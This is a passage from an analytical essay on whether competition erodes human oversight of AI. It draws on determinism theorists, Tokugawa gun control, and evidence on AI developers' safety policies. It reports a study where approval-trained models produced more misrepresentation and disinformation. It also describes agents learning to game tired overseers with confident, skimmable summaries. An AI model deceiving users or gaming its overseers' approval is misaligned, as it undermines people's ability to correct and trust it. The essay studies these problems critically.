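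Winner attributes the process partly to the structure of large technical systems and partly to people's willingness to let change continue with little interference. Ellul also mentions this willingness, but Winner gives it more weight, which makes his theory less bleak because habits of non-interference can change.

### Could technology have gone otherwise?

The main objection to these theories is that people shape technology at every stage. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, presents this as the general view of historians who have closely studied where technologies come from. They find that technologies "are not autonomous but are social products", which democracies can control. If different groups want different things from a device, its final form depends on which group gets its way, so it could have turned out differently.

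Ellul's own book contains some good evidence for this. Swiss soldiers in the sixteenth century carried a great sword that came in at least nine forms, mostly because smiths had their own methods and tastes. Ellul accepts that culture governed technique in this way until the eighteenth century, and argues that efficiency has since driven out other considerations. But he also reports that companies bought patents to keep new machines out of use, and that in 1933 the machinery of England's largest glass factory was bought up and destroyed. He takes such cases as a sign that technique will eventually crush capitalism, though they show more directly that owners could block an efficient machine when it threatened their investments.

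Ellul has two replies. One is that his claim covers techniques as a whole, not any particular one. In *Confronting the Technological Society*, Matlack (2014) describes Ellul as holding that the whole complex has outgrown human control even if people can govern individual technologies. The distinction is reasonable, since banning one pesticide doesn't end the search for more efficient farming. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because no single ban or redesign can count against it.

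Ellul's other reply makes this problem worse. He says that when a state intervenes in technical matters, it acts either on sentiment or theory, and achieves nothing, or on political technique, and merely adds one technique to another. Suppose a law requires a person to approve certain decisions by AI. Ellul's theory fits if companies ignore the law, and it also fits if inspectors enforce the law successfully, because they are using technique. Since the theory fits either result, it can't be used to judge whether the law is worth passing.

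Winner's position is easier to defend because he concedes more. He accepts Jacob Schmookler's finding that markets have substantially influenced which inventions people develop, and denies only that such forces are always decisive. He also points out that "society" doesn't make these choices as a body. A technology can therefore be entirely a social product and still be outside most people's control. Aristotle Onassis, for example, decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers decided how to design them. When a badly built tanker breaks up and oil covers a beach, the people who live there "do not remember having been consulted".

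Winner's best example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their district in the 1960s for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer became wild and the herds shrank, possibly because the chases overstrained pregnant females. The Skolt Sámi had been nearly equal, but they quickly became unequal as many families who couldn't afford to buy and maintain snowmobiles sold their animals and left herding.

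Pelto concluded that neither technology nor culture alone explained what had happened, and that differences between individuals mattered a good deal. The study gives some support to both sides. The Skolts adopted the snowmobile deliberately, for their own reasons, and the machine didn't require them to abandon winter herding. But they didn't choose the wild reindeer or the new inequality that followed.

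Winner uses the case to distinguish a choice from an adaptation to conditions created by other people's choices. The first herders to buy snowmobiles could have kept using skis. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only organized groups of snowmobiles could round them up, so herding on skis was no longer practical, even for those who preferred it. Early on, the Skolts might have used the machines only for fishing trips or agreed to continue some of the winter herding. Later, they would also have had to tame the reindeer again.

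## What competition adds to the older theses

The Skolt herders who preferred skis had to give up either the skis or the herding, though nobody had convinced them that snowmobiles were better. Ellul and Winner both mention rivalry, but neither makes it the main reason a society would end up with technology its members didn't want. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, made rivalry the main reason.

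### Dafoe's answer

Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, holds that rivalry between societies narrows the range of social and technical arrangements that last, whatever people prefer. A society can organize its work, weapons and cities however it likes for a while, but to keep going it needs to get resources and hold on to them against neighbors who trade and fight. If its arrangements do badly at either, it eventually loses to its rivals or copies them. Opponents of technological determinism say that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe's reply, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours in 2025, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

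Dafoe describes several levels of selection. A person can build almost anything in a workshop, but making it common takes money, so it has to survive economic competition. A society that wants to keep it must also survive its enemies. His doctoral thesis places the environment above both levels, because a society can beat every rival and still ruin the land it lives on.

One of Dafoe's examples is British electricity. Towns ran their own power stations for decades, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited British ideas of democracy better than a national system would have. In Dafoe's account, this lasted until the Second World War, when the extra cost became excessive. But Parliament had already passed a law in 1926 to create a national grid, so the date is doubtful, and cost may have mattered more than war.

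Dafoe also uses the theory to explain why scholars of technology disagree so much. Those who study one invention closely find people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning designs, while those who compare centuries find that transport keeps getting faster and buildings taller. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. In his analogy, scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks laugh at a traveler who says the Moon moves the sea. The traveler is right about the tides, though nobody watching ripples on a pond would notice the Moon's effect. Similarly, war is rare in the history of one workshop, but few societies avoid it for several hundred years.

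So a company that kept human approvals for ten years and prospered would be weak evidence against Dafoe's theory. This makes the theory hard to test, like Ellul's, but it does at least predict that societies with dangerous rivals should adopt new technology faster than those without. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that they do, because leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to enact policies that speed adoption.

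Competition can also work without anyone losing. Governments imagine a war they might lose and reform before it happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the plane. Dafoe admits that this makes it hard to identify what caused the reforms. Somebody who studied such a government would find officials who believed in progress or national greatness, and could reasonably conclude, roughly as Ellul does, that the belief caused the reforms. To tell whether belief or competition was the cause, one would need to know whether the belief would survive if the rivals disappeared.

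### Kaczynski's self-propagating systems

Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology, made a more explicit selection argument in his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. He uses the term "self-propagating system" for anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, including living things, companies, nations and political movements. He argues that selection among these systems favors those that take short-term advantages and ignore long-term consequences.

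His illustration is a forest divided among small kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army, so it conquers kingdoms that spare their forests. Eventually the reckless kingdoms control the whole region, the loss of the forest destroys their farmland, and they all collapse.

The outcome of the story depends on whether the conquest comes before the damage. If the reckless kingdoms need fifty years to conquer their neighbors but ruin their soil in thirty, the careful kingdom survives. Kaczynski thought the collapse of technological society was close to certain, but to justify that he would have to know that the damage always comes after the conquest. His argument does add to Dafoe's the point that rivalry may remove arrangements that would have worked better in the long run, so an arrangement's success against its competitors is little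 evidence that it is sustainable.

### Four questions

The older theses and the selection arguments differ most clearly on four questions:

| | What spreads? | What drives it? | Must people share a belief in efficiency? | What would stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Efficient methods of every kind | The search for the one best method | Yes, nearly everyone does | A general war, a mass assertion of freedom, or God |
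| Winner | Large technical systems and the needs they create | Unforeseen effects, and people's habit of not interfering | No, but they must let change continue | Giving up that habit |
| Alexander | Whatever wins, at the expense of other values | Incentives and selection | No | Coordination that somebody can enforce |
| Christiano | The pursuit of measurable goals, and AI that seeks influence | Trial and error in training, with competition making it hard to stop | No | AI that tries to do what its operators want |
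| Hendrycks | AI agents with traits that help them spread | Competition among the people who use them | No | Better training incentives and institutions |

Competition adds most on the third question. Ellul's automatic choice, like the surgeon's, requires people to agree on what to measure. In the selection arguments, even if a thousand fish farmers all prefer a clean lake, one who doesn't care enough about it is enough to start the trouble.

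But the selection arguments still partly depend on a shared standard. A firm that drops its checks gains business only if customers reward low prices and speed, so the customers, rather than the firm, must believe in efficiency. If customers paid more for supervised work and could recognize it, the same competition would spread supervision. In war, however, an army can defeat an enemy that doesn't value efficiency, which is one reason to expect the argument to apply more strictly to armed states than to companies.

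### A world with one secure power

Suppose one government ruled the world and nobody could overthrow or outgrow it. Its tax office uses software to calculate refunds, and a thousand clerks approve them. The software alone would get one refund in a thousand wrong. The clerks are tired and sometimes overrule the software when it is right, so with them the office gets three in a thousand wrong.

According to the competition argument, the pressure to remove the clerks should ease, because no rival tax office will take over if this one stays slow. The government can keep them if it wants people who understand how the system works. Ellul would expect the clerks to go anyway. Officials would see three errors where there could be one, and would struggle to defend the clerks with any argument that wasn't numerical. On Winner's account, the officials might never clearly decide to remove the clerks.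 They could stop replacing those who retired, then discover that nobody left could follow the calculations.

A single power wouldn't necessarily end competition inside its borders. Kaczynski expected the parts of a dominant system to fight each other once they no longer faced a common enemy. Departments might compete for budgets, and the government might let companies compete because it liked the results. The selection among AI agents that Hendrycks describes would then continue within that state. The prediction that pressure eases therefore applies only to the kinds of rivalry the government suppresses.

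Even if the clerks left in every version, rivalry could make it harder to bring them back. A government without rivals could rehire them if it was willing to pay their salaries and accept a few more mistakes, but a country in an arms race might also have to accept a military disadvantage.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main historical case is fairly close to this thought experiment. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867, took power after more than a century of civil war and largely closed the country to foreigners. According to Dafoe, they brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan "lost the technology".

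The familiar version of this story comes from Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, who claimed in a 1979 book that the Japanese had stopped using guns for more than two hundred years. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) expressed doubt that an oddity in a peaceful, feudal and closed country could prove this.

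Japanese historians have since rejected the basic facts of that account. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that peasants often owned more guns than warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them the next year. Workshops in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 alone. Historians estimate that between 150,000 and 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period, so Japan had not lost the technology.

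The race to make more and better guns did stop. By around 1700, Sakai's output had fallen to about 500 guns a year or fewer. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, but they kept using matchlocks, an older design that needs a burning cord to fire. The shogunate licensed gunmaking and made regional lords spend much of their income on compulsory stays in the capital, where their wives and heirs lived as hostages. According to an account quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, once the lords couldn't get guns, the government had no need to produce any itself. The competition argument predicts that an arms race will reverse like this once one power is secure.

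The corrected history is also more relevant to human oversight than Perrin's version, because it shows people keeping a dangerous technology and supervising it. Peasants used guns mainly to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. Domains kept registers, and villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village thought him selfish and gave it to someone else. Peasants also had to report gun repairs, which must have been inconvenient when boar were eating the crops, but no neighboring country with looser rules forced the villages to give up the system. It worked reasonably well until the nineteenth century, when growing numbers of landless outlaws got hold of illegal guns.

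Peace relied partly on brutal threats. An order of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. The villages had local discretion, but under a government that would tolerate no challenge.

Foreign pressure ended the arrangement. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannons and demanded trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country itself, so it had to let the lords rearm, although this could make some of them too powerful to control. The shogunate fell within fifteen years, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

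This supports Dafoe's claim that a society can reject what competition requires only until a stronger outsider takes an interest in it. Japan was protected by the sea, so it had more time than a country on the Asian steppe would have had. But the gun laws probably made little difference, since even twice as many matchlocks wouldn't have stopped a steam warship. Japan was vulnerable because it had missed the early industrial revolution, as had many countries that never restricted guns.

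Tokugawa Japan is weaker evidence against Ellul than it seems. He thought culture still governed technique everywhere until the eighteenth century, so he wouldn't expect Tokugawa Japan to put efficiency first. He could also count its registers, checkpoints and hostage-taking as techniques of government, and these flourished. A fair test between the two theories would need an industrial society without serious rivals, and there has never been one. Monopolies and public agencies are the nearest substitute, since they use modern methods but can often survive being slow.

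### Is there enough time for selection?

Japan's arrangements lasted for generations, but modern technology changes within a few years. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this leaves selection little time to act on institutions. An institution that suits one level of technology may have only begun to spread when the technology changes and gives a different institution the advantage. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does.

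This objection can be strong. In the earlier growth example, if a new technology canceled the unsupervised firms' two-point advantage after five years, their market share would have risen only from 10% to just under 11%.

One reply is that AI systems can go through generations much faster than institutions. If users replaced or copied agents every week, those with the same two-point advantage would have half the market in a little over two years. But this depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao assume cycles of three months to a year, and at that rate the same change would take 30 to 122 years. Fast selection among agents also doesn't speed up selection among the companies, courts and ministries that use them. Those institutions might keep the same rules while the agents running under them changed completely.

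A better reply, I think it fair to say on the arithmetic alone, concerns which traits keep their advantage.

A new technology may change which management method works best, and selection then has to start again. But if waiting for a person's approval is a disadvantage under each new technology, the gains from not waiting keep adding up. Rapid change therefore protects human approvals only if some of the changes make them worth the delay.

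Competitors who fear losing can also remove human approvals before selection has had time to act. Assadi adds that technical change may eventually slow, which would give selection the time it now lacks.

### The claim that AI's course is already set

The strongest recent restatement of determinism is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the manifesto of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival. The manifesto, which also encourages readers to apply for a job at Mechanize, concludes that AI will replace human workers whatever anyone decides and that this will be good.

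Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea separately at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for making aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs had no contact with Europe before the Spanish arrived, yet they also had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The similarity was limited, though, since they had no iron tools or wheeled transport.

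Barnett and colleagues also respond to counterexamples, arguing that restrictions fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. On their account, governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning has stayed off limits because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But governments couldn't prevent nuclear weapons from spreading to many countries, because nothing else is nearly as destructive.

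This rule is sensible, but it doesn't show that human oversight will disappear. Supervised AI is a substitute for unsupervised AI, so if it works nearly as well, the rule implies that governments could require it, as they restricted nuclear power. Governments built nuclear weapons under intense competition and still kept the decision to fire them in human hands, largely because an unauthorized launch would be a disaster for the country that launched.

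The essay's example has a similar gap. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. But a hotel that bought the robots could still employ somebody to inspect the rooms and switch off any robot that was breaking the furniture. The example is good evidence that competition would replace the cleaners, but not that it would replace the inspector.

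In *Technocalvinism*, a reply whose title compares the essay to belief in predestination, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Dafoe considers this idea important but hard to carry out, because somebody has to find two workable paths that others aren't already pursuing and predict where each will lead. His best example is the seat belt, which inventors could have developed before cars existed.

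*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the essay ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. People coordinate badly now, but a civilization that acted deliberately could choose which of the available technologies to pursue. Whether such a civilization will develop is an open question. But technology will stay on the course the essay describes only if the rivalry driving it continues, and the essay assumes this more than it argues for it.

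### What efficiency leaves out

In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized the habit of judging everything by economic efficiency, which he thinks is common among people who forecast the future of AI. His examples include Hanson, Christiano and Shulman. He argues that efficiency often undermines autonomy, roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile.

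American companies, for instance, saved money by moving manufacturing abroad, and even the US military's supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. Annual accounts showed the savings but not the loss of autonomy, which would matter most in a conflict with China. Ngo adds that power often depends on what would happen in the worst case. A ruler who executes a few people for disloyalty can frighten everyone else into obedience. Similarly, a supplier that could cut a country off may win concessions without doing so.

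Human oversight has the same weakness in a company's accounts. A company might pay fifty people who could run its warehouses if the AI failed. In most years they would look like waste, and a rival without them would report higher profits. They would be worth their wages only in a year when the AI failed or its vendor tripled the price because it knew the company couldn't leave.

Ngo concedes that the economic forecasters have done well so far, predicting both the spread of AI and the enormous investment in it. But he conjectures that economic reasoning works best while institutions are stable and that political conflict matters more over longer periods. He also values groups that insulate themselves from commercial pressure, such as the Amish, because they can try ways of living that competition would rule out for a business. The Amish avoid much modern technology and are growing quickly,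 so a group can be fit without being efficient. But they live under the protection of a country with a modern army, as one would expect from Dafoe's theory.

Winner had also argued that a narrow view of efficiency misses how early choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit", a warning Butterick quotes in *Extinction-level capitalism*. Winner compared new technologies to laws or the founding of a state, because they set a framework that later generations have to live within. A selection model can show how many firms use unsupervised agents, but it doesn't normally include who took part in the first decision or whether those who came later still had a choice.

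The older authors also noticed that people's wishes change along with their tools. Most versions of the selection argument treat those wishes as fixed, which allows the conclusion that competition produces a result nobody wants. Assadi allows for change by calling a future evolutionary if almost no one would have chosen it before the competition began, even if people like it by the time it arrives. Winner's schools came to value what a machine could score, and Butler's philosopher expected people to accept their new position in exchange for cheaper food and clothing. If most people one day said in a survey that they were happy to leave AI unsupervised, supervision might have become unnecessary, or people might have forgotten its purpose.

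## Evidence on whether competition removes human checks

A survey could find that people are content with unsupervised AI without showing how they came to feel that way. Similarly, a drop in the number of human approvals at a company doesn't show why the company dropped them. It may have done so because a rival was gaining on it, because its staff found approvals tedious, or because the software no longer made the mistakes that approvals used to catch. Only the first explanation supports the argument that competition selects against oversight.

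Good evidence for that argument would show three things:

- Human checks on AI fell.
- Rivalry caused the fall, not convenience or greater reliability.
- Competitors that kept their checks lost ground to those that dropped them.

An ideal study would follow companies that use the same AI agent for the same work but face different numbers of rivals. If the companies with more rivals stopped requiring human approval sooner, convenience and the agent's reliability couldn't easily explain the difference. The study would also have to track for years what happened to the companies that kept requiring approval. Otherwise, it couldn't rule out that competition removes checks only because managers wrongly believe that keeping them would harm their companies.

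### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled experiment. El and Zou trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Simulated voters evaluated campaign statements in the same way, and simulated readers evaluated posts. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

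El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, looked for problems such as claims that the product description didn't support. With text feedback, the results were:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
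| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in social media posts also increased for both models. Llama's disinformation on social media was the only problem that became rarer.

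The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. The sales figure comes from a run with the simpler kind of training, after which simulated customers chose Llama's pitch in 56.3% of contests and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%). Only the social media figures come from the same run, in which Qwen's engagement rose by 7.5 points, disinformation by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior by 16.3%.

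Percentage increases also make some small changes look large. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the 0.32-point increase could easily be noise. Qwen's increase in disinformation is less likely to be noise, because it went from about 17 posts to about 49 and the repeated checks agreed closely.

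El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, based on demographic profiles instead of biographies. The trained models won slightly more often, on average, than they had with the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell a little.

The sales figures also allow a rough estimate of how much deception contributed to winning. After training with text feedback, Llama won 5.9 more contests per hundred than it would have in an even match. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 pitches per hundred. Even if every flagged pitch won, and an ordinary pitch in its place would have won half the time, the flagged pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 extra wins. Most of the advantage must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered acceptable, so a company could delete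 every flagged pitch and keep most of its new sales, though some of the remaining pitches may have contained exaggerations that GPT-4o let through.

El and Zou partly addressed the limitations of simulated customers by showing pairs of pitches to people. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama's pitch 520 times (56.2%), almost exactly matching the simulation. But nobody bought anything, so the test didn't measure how customers react when a product doesn't match its pitch. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who received a plastic case could return it and write an angry review, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalize invented details. They also point out that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping, which would make simulated customers a fairly realistic audience.

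The experiment is indirect evidence about human checks because nobody was supervising the models before training, so there was no check to remove. Training for approval probably caused the additional disinformation, but a monopolist who trained a model to sell more would get the same effect. The untrained models lost mainly because they were less persuasive, not because they were more honest. The experiment does suggest that competing for an audience can create more misconduct for human checkers to catch, which makes removing them more dangerous.

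One check stopped part of El and Zou's project. OpenAI rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o mini through its service because the job involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### How people supervise coding agents

There is much better evidence that one human check, approving an agent's actions one by one, has declined. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with its models from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%.

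Experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the increase is modest, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

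Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest uninterrupted turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most people still gave the agent small jobs.

None of this shows that rivalry was the cause. Greater reliability is a strong alternative explanation, since people may reasonably check a tool less when it fails less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

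Convenience is another possible explanation, since approvals were on by default and some users may have turned them off as soon as they found the setting. The comparison by experience may also be skewed, because people who dislike supervising every step can use the agent for more things and so may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. If so, the rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits.

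The longest turns became shorter again after mid-January, which counts slightly against the competitive explanation. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If competition were the main reason for giving agents more freedom, people should give them more of it at work than in their spare time. But the number of users also doubled in those weeks, which could explain the decline by itself.

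Anthropic also looked at tool calls, or individual actions, by customers' own agents outside Claude Code. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex tasks. Approving each action gets harder as the number of actions grows. A company might therefore supervise its agents less closely just because it gives them more complex work, without deciding to remove a check or thinking about its competitors.

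Agents can also ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This keeps people involved with fairly little effort, but it depends on the agent recognizing when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

Competition might still matter among the companies that sell these tools. Cursor, which makes a competing coding product, has also replaced many approval requests with an automatic reviewer. According to Cursor's *Auto-review*, the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and explains why, and the agent can then often find a safer way to continue. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. If programmers abandon tools that ask for approval too often, competition would push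 all vendors to ask less. Evidence for this would be customers switching tools because of approval requests, or a vendor losing market share because it kept them. Usage figures from a single vendor can't show either.

### What happens to the people who oversee agents

Anthropic's more hopeful interpretation requires experienced users to be good at noticing when to step in. Mitchell and colleagues expect the opposite in their August 2026 paper. They apply the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that requires them to step in.

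People who oversee AI agents have to follow a plan that may change while the agent carries it out, and read material faster than anyone can absorb it. After approving many harmless requests, they stop paying attention. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming their own opinion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

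They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often count a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce agents that write summaries like that. The next users would have even less reason to look closely. This resembles the reward-seeking found in some trained models, with the tired user as the grader.

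*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Some of that research concerns chatbots or students writing essays, so the results may not carry over to professionals managing agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns pages to read while an agent takes actions. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to worry that people won't adapt, but they don't show how much skill working overseers have lost.

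Companies could measure the quality of oversight by planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing whether overseers catch them, as the paper suggests. If experienced Claude Code users caught more planted errors than beginners, their higher rate of interruption would look like skilled supervision. If they caught fewer, that rate would be much less reassuring. Companies could also track whether people spend less time on each review while continuing to approve everything.

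The review makes a good case that human checks can weaken while remaining in place, which a count of approvals would miss. But most of the causes it describes, such as fatigue and lack of practice, would also affect a public agency with no rivals. Competition could weaken checks through customers' preferences. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that they trust flattering models more than less flattering ones. A vendor whose product made people stop and think could therefore lose customers to one whose product didn't. The paper still recommends features that reduce overreliance. It also recommends that employers stop rewarding overseers for the volume of work they approve, which would be difficult for employers under pressure to produce more.

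### What developers promised, and what they changed

AI developers have been unusually open about how rivals influence their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need, and in 2025 the company added a clause about competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

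OpenAI said it included the clause because the frontier might shift, but it gave broader reasons for revising the framework as a whole. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's earlier models had been too limited to pose severe risks even without safeguards, and that stronger ones would need more planning and coordination. When OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements in 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

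The conditions on the clause are sensible, but once one developer has released a dangerous system, a second can still argue that its own release adds little to the total risk. A rule of staying somewhat safer than the most careless rival also lets that rival influence everyone's standards. The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivalry to matter and wanted room to respond, but permission to weaken safeguards isn't evidence that the company has weakened them.

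Anthropic went further in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it wouldn't promise to follow alone.

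Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a multipolar trap, and Anthropic believed it was in danger of being caught in it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

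But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivalry in its announcement. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards might have been impossible for any single company. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND's judgment that the strictest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer with no rivals would also have had trouble measuring the risk and putting those safeguards in place.

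Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and a reckless one overtakes it, "has not yet arisen". Competition influenced the decision through a forecast, which can be enough to remove a commitment but doesn't show that keeping it would have been ruinous. Companies also have some reason to emphasize rivals when explaining an unpopular decision, since that sounds better than saying they wanted more freedom or revenue. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by an insider, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

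The promise that Anthropic dropped was an important check, because the ability to stop is the part of human oversight that matters most in the gravest versions of the argument. Other checks grew at the same time. The new policy requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also keeps some promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
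- If all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

These promises make Anthropic's explanation partly testable. If rivalry was the real obstacle, the company should slow down when it has a comfortable lead. If it found other reasons to continue at full speed, rivalry would look more like an excuse.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps both promises and adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In November Anthropic did something similar, postponing its next model's main training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports the decision, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces chief executive Dario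 Amodei's explanation. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, because the company gave up time while its rivals were close behind. But the delay was short and voluntary, and unlike a promise to pause under stated conditions, the freedom to pause doesn't constrain executives who would rather continue. It is too early to say whether Anthropic will lose its position because of the delay.

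Amodei (2026) thinks competition can sometimes improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. He has an interest in this account, but it has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei also grants that commercial pressure toward lower standards is "very real", and in the same essay he proposes laws to slow development across the industry.

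### The dispute over military use

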